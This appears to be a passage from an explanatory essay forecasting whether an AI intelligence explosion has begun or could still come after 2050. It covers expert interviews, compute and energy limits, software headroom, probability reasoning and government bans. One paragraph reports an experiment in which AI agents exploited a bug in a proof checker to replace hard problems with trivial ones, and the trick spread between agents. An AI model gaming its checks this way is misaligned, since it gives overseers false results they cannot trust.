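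Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad.

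Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One explanation is that company researchers see new models first. A former employee of a leading lab recalled that earlier predictions of obstacles "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics are under pressure to be skeptical, and one said that researchers who raised the subject could be derided as crackpots.

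Field and colleagues did not choose a random sample, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews also predate nearly all the progress described above. Several participants named 40-hour tasks as a milestone on the way to automated research. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could beat human researchers on at least some tests of AI research, even when the humans had 40 hours to work on a problem. Some of the sceptics might answer differently now.

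A small set of forecasts from the same summer was more cautious. METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

### Has the acceleration begun?

The most direct evidence of an acceleration is METR's November estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it. Large-scale reinforcement learning was the likely reason. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same method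 later, and people are crediting AI with a speed-up that human researchers produced.

This is a strong objection, because each company seems to have sped up only once. If AI's contribution were growing and driving progress, the pace should keep rising. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the 2024 speed-up. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures, but not on a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not trained their models for such conditions. A new training method can apparently greatly speed up progress on some measures without any self-improvement.

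Still, AI is probably speeding up its own development, which makes this a modest intelligence acceleration. Agents now do work that used to occupy highly paid researchers, and companies give them computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. A reasonable upper estimate is that AI has so far doubled the overall pace at the leading companies, and the true effect may be well below that.

The acceleration is probably not self-sustaining. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, so nobody has seen how fast progress would be if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Progress in 2027 could help distinguish the two explanations of Anthropic's speed-up. If a late start with reinforcement learning caused it, progress should continue at its new, faster rate. If AI's own research caused it, progress should keep accelerating, even in months when the company adds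 few new chips.

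## If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2050, could one come later?

If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2050, people will have good reason to doubt that one is coming. They should doubt it more if human-level AI has existed for, say, fifteen years, because AI systems able to do AI research will have had plenty of time to improve themselves explosively and won't have done so. If human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, that possibility will still be untested.

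### What would 2050 without an explosion show?

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a similar problem. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left.

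The same reasoning applies to an explosion. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion is possible at all. If it is possible, suppose it has a 70% chance of coming by 2050, a 20% chance of coming later and a 10% chance of never coming, perhaps because people prevent it. Out of 100 futures, 35 then have an explosion by 2050. Of the other 65, an explosion is possible in 15 and comes later in 10. For someone who reaches 2050 without one, the chances are

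possible at all: 15 ÷ 65 ≈ 23%

still to come: 10 ÷ 65 ≈ 15%

If no explosion has happened by 2050, the chance of one ever happening falls from 45% to 15%, although the chance of one after 2050 rises slightly, from 10% to 15%. The result depends heavily on the initial estimate. Someone who began 80% sure that an explosion was possible would still give a later one a 36% chance.

These figures include futures with and without human-level AI. To separate them, suppose that human-level AI arrives well before 2050 in 30 of the 50 futures where an explosion is impossible. Where an explosion is possible, it would usually follow human-level AI within a few years, so suppose that human-level AI arrives that early in only 3 of the 15 such futures that have had no explosion by 2050.

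| Out of 100 imagined futures | Explosion possible | Explosion impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion by 2050 | 35 | 0 |
| Human-level AI for years, but no explosion | 3 | 30 |
| No human-level AI yet | 12 | 20 |

A later explosion is possible in only 3 of 33 futures (9%) if human-level AI has already existed for years, and in 12 of 32 (38%) if it doesn't exist. If two thirds of the possible explosions happen in each case, the chance of a later one is 6% with human-level AI and 25% without it.

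The gap is so large because human-level AI would let companies suddenly run millions of competent AI researchers, which is probably the largest single increase in research effort that AI development will ever see. If the returns to that effort were well above 1, progress would speed up within a few years. Fifteen years of ordinary progress would therefore be strong evidence that returns are low or that a bottleneck is limiting research.

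The absence of an intelligence explosion by 2050 would not prove that one could never happen. Ord points out that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will eventually reach infinity, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. The inference also fails if governments had banned self-improvement, or if human-level AI had arrived only in 2049, because self-improvement would hardly have been tried.

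Failing to build human-level AI by 2050 would suggest that AI research is harder than it looks in 2026. Research that gets harder is one of the main things that could prevent an intelligence explosion, so the chance in the example falls from 50% to 38%.

### Fewer people and flatter budgets

Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) gives one reason to expect slower progress after 2050. In his theory, income per person grows in the long run only if the number of people looking for new ideas grows, and that number can't keep growing faster than the population. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. More than 80% came from better education, better use of talent and a larger share of people doing research. Those sources will run out, because the shares of people who go to university or do research can't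 rise forever. Jones therefore concludes that growth could slow markedly.

Women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, so the population may shrink. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) shows that if it does, living standards in standard models stagnate instead of growing exponentially.

AI progress could slow severely once spending on AI reaches its limits. Research effort has roughly tripled each year, but it might then grow only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year. With returns of 1, efficiency grows at the same rate as effort, so software that now becomes three times as efficient every year would eventually improve by only 3% a year. If human-level AI had not arrived before that slowdown, it might take a very long time.

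But this argument has little bearing on what happens once AI can do the research, because the number of researchers would then depend on chips instead of births. Jones himself mentions that AI might replace people as researchers. Genewein and colleagues note that if AI did the research and effective compute grew tenfold a year, research effort could increase eighteen-fold in little more than a year, as much as Moore's law needed over four decades. Even if effective compute grew only 1.5-fold a year after 2050, the same increase would take about seven years. Shrinking populations could therefore delay the start of an explosion, perhaps for generations, but would do little to stop one already under way.

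### How close are the physical limits?

According to *Landauer's limit*, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives this minimum as about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. It also estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, so the laws of physics allow a cheap device with the computing power of a brain.

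Chips will probably stop becoming more energy-efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit. They need extra energy to store bits reliably, they switch many transistors for each calculation, and they charge the wires between those transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up these energy uses for CMOS chips, the kind that nearly all computers use. Its central estimate is that such chips can become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

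The energy efficiency of chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. Today's kind of chip can improve about 200-fold before it reaches its limit. That is between seven and eight doublings, so at that pace it would reach the limit in about 2044.

The limit also restricts how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at $3,000. If chips became free and 200 times as energy-efficient, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to about $15. Computing would then be about 2,200 times cheaper than in 2023 and would get no cheaper unless electricity did. If computing per dollar kept growing at its long-run rate of 1.5-fold a year, it would reach that point in the early 2040s.

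New kinds of hardware could go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, calculates that Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The chips of 2025 managed about 10^13, so they could become about three million times as efficient, which would take until the early 2080s at the usual pace of improvement. *Reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that limit, but would require substantially different chip designs.

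People could also build more chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing could use up to 1% of the energy that Earth gives off. With the best possible chips of today's kind, that would allow about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, or four trillion times as many as Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. The model's range for this figure spans nearly seven orders of magnitude, but even its low end is more than a billion times what Gemini Ultra used.

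### Has software used up its easy improvements?

Software matters most for a sudden explosion, and its limits are the hardest to estimate. Forethought starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. Training a model two generations beyond GPT-4 might take 10^29, so training could become at least 100,000 times as efficient. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by another 10^4 to 10^10, which puts the middle of the range at a trillionfold improvement (10^12). This estimate assumes that an operation on a chip is about as useful as one in the brain, and nobody knows whether that is true.

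At the present pace of threefold a year, developers would use up even a trillionfold improvement in about 25 years, or by 2050. Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find would then apply more strongly, because hardly any large improvements would be left.

How much software can still improve also determines the returns to research effort that an explosion would need. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. In the growth equation, with λ (how much extra researchers help) at 0.6, progress becomes twelve times as fast within 40 doublings only if the returns are at least about 1.2. If people had used up half of those doublings by 2050, the returns would have to be at least 1.4. Returns of 1.05 would keep progress accelerating, but software would reach its limits long before years of progress took only months. A large jump in the number of researchers at the start would lower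 these thresholds.

If software had improved a trillionfold by 2050, human-level AI would almost certainly have arrived, and little room would be left for a later software explosion. But if human-level AI had not arrived by then, software progress would probably have slowed early, with much room for improvement remaining.

### Which ceiling would AI hit first?

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which self-improving AI might stop. They would bind at very different levels.

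| Ceiling | Where it would probably bind | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Far above human level; even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems for long | Nothing |
| Energy and materials | Far above human level, when AI uses a large part of the energy available on Earth or from the Sun | Expansion to other stars, which would be very slow |
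| Today's kind of chip | About 200 times the efficiency of an H100, perhaps in the 2040s | New hardware |
| Neural networks | Unknown; possibly near human level, possibly far above it | A new kind of AI |
| Training data | Near human level for skills that people rarely write down, much higher in mathematics | Experience and experiments, which take time |
| Flaws in the first self-improving AI | At any level, even soon after it starts | Starting again from a different system |

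The limits of intelligence and energy would end an explosion but not prevent one. The limit of today's chips might matter more, because it could leave AI researchers short of affordable computing. The last three limits could stop AI close to human level, so they are the ones that could prevent an explosion.

Genewein and colleagues describe one such ceiling, which they call the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would probably not arrive at general relativity, however much text it had. If AI can't form new concepts from raw observations, each system might level off near human ability. Large groups of such systems could still achieve more than any person, and a new training method might remove the barrier.

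Self-improving AI could also go wrong because nobody can measure whether it is improving. Genewein and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI agents had to prove difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents, though some protested and reported it. AI that redesigned itself to score well on a faulty test could waste years of research. Faulty tests seem a more plausible reason for an explosion to fail early than any law of physics, but people can improve tests, so the barrier isn't permanent.

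### Could governments prevent one permanently?

Governments could restrict self-improvement even if it were technically possible. Ord's suggestions include speed limits on how much AI may improve each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability, and bans on some methods. An enforced speed limit would by definition prevent an explosion, which would require years of progress to happen in months.

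Such rules would be hard to keep in force because every major country would have to cooperate, and Genewein and colleagues expect economic and military competition to work against that. A serious accident could change public opinion enough to overcome the competition for a while.

Enforcement would also get harder if AI became cheaper to develop. If chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a training run that costs $4 billion today would cost about $1,200 in ten years. Inspectors can find a giant data centre, but they would have little chance of finding everyone with $1,200 worth of chips. A lasting ban would therefore have to slow the improvement of chips and algorithms as well. Even a successful ban would show only that people had chosen not to have an explosion.

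### How could an explosion come late?

**A new kind of AI** is the most likely source of a late explosion. Genewein and colleagues mention chips that work more like neurons, analog computing, and models that learn mainly by acting instead of by predicting text. They consider such changes almost impossible to forecast. A new method could raise the limit on what neural networks can do and give researchers new, easy improvements to make. In a world that already had human-level AI, millions of AI systems could start working on those improvements immediately, with far cheaper computing than today's. But a new method could also bring a single jump and then ordinary progress. Progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed around the time reasoning models arrived, but no explosion followed.

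**Chip factories and robots** are more likely to speed up economic growth than to set off an intelligence explosion. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human manual workers and makes them about as productive as the best workers today. Once those gains run out, companies have a strong reason to build robots, which can build more factories and robots. If the number of chips then doubled every year, that would transform the economy, but the computing power used in the largest training runs already grows faster, at fourfold a year. The extra chips could still set off an explosion if they relieved a shortage of computing power that had been holding back automated research.

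Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* considers it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated all AI research, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds back other technology. If it isn't, robots and factories might multiply slowly even with superhuman AI.

Brain emulation would matter mainly if nobody had found another route to human-level AI. Kurzweil's upper estimate for simulating every neuron in detail was 10^19 calculations a second. On H100 chips, that would use about 7 megawatts and cost around $700 an hour in electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At the practical limit of energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, the electricity would cost about $3.50 an hour. Emulated workers might therefore become affordable only in the 2040s or later, even if brain scanning were ready sooner.

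By then, today's kind of chip would have little room left to improve, so brain emulations running on it could not keep getting faster. Companies could still make millions of copies of them, which would bring the kind of rapid economic growth Hanson describes. An intelligence explosion would follow only if the copies invented better hardware or a form of AI that was easier to improve than a brain.

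**The end of a ban** could bring an explosion very quickly. Suppose governments allowed human-level AI for ordinary work from 2035 but kept it out of AI research until 2060. Companies would by then have 25 years' worth of chips and could move millions of AI workers into research within days. If returns to the extra research were high, progress might accelerate faster than it would have in 2035. If they were low, there would be a burst of progress while researchers caught up, which might still count as a brief explosion. Relaxing the rules gradually would make either outcome less sudden.

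### Impossible, unlikely or only delayed?

None of these arguments shows that a late explosion is impossible. Physical limits leave much room above human ability, and Thorstad says that his reasons for scepticism don't make an explosion physically impossible. The closest thing to a proof would be showing that each round of self-improvement takes a minimum time that no technology could shorten. If every new AI system needed a year of real-world testing, for example, progress could hardly become explosive. But nobody has shown that such a minimum exists, and simulations or better experiments might shorten the testing.

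An explosion after 2050 would be unlikely if human-level AI had already existed for ten or fifteen years and companies had been free to use it for research. A 5% to 10% chance seems reasonable, nearly all of it from the possibility that someone invents a new kind of AI. The estimate should keep falling with each later decade without an explosion, since there would be less room left for improvement and AI researchers would be less likely to have missed a method that worked.

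If human-level AI had not arrived by 2050, an intelligence explosion might only be delayed, and the chance of a later one seems to be about one in four. That estimate could be too high, mainly because research effort might stop growing before anyone reached human level. If a ban had prevented an explosion, people in 2050 would know little more about self-improving AI than people do now, so their estimate should be close to today's, reduced only by the chance that the ban would last.
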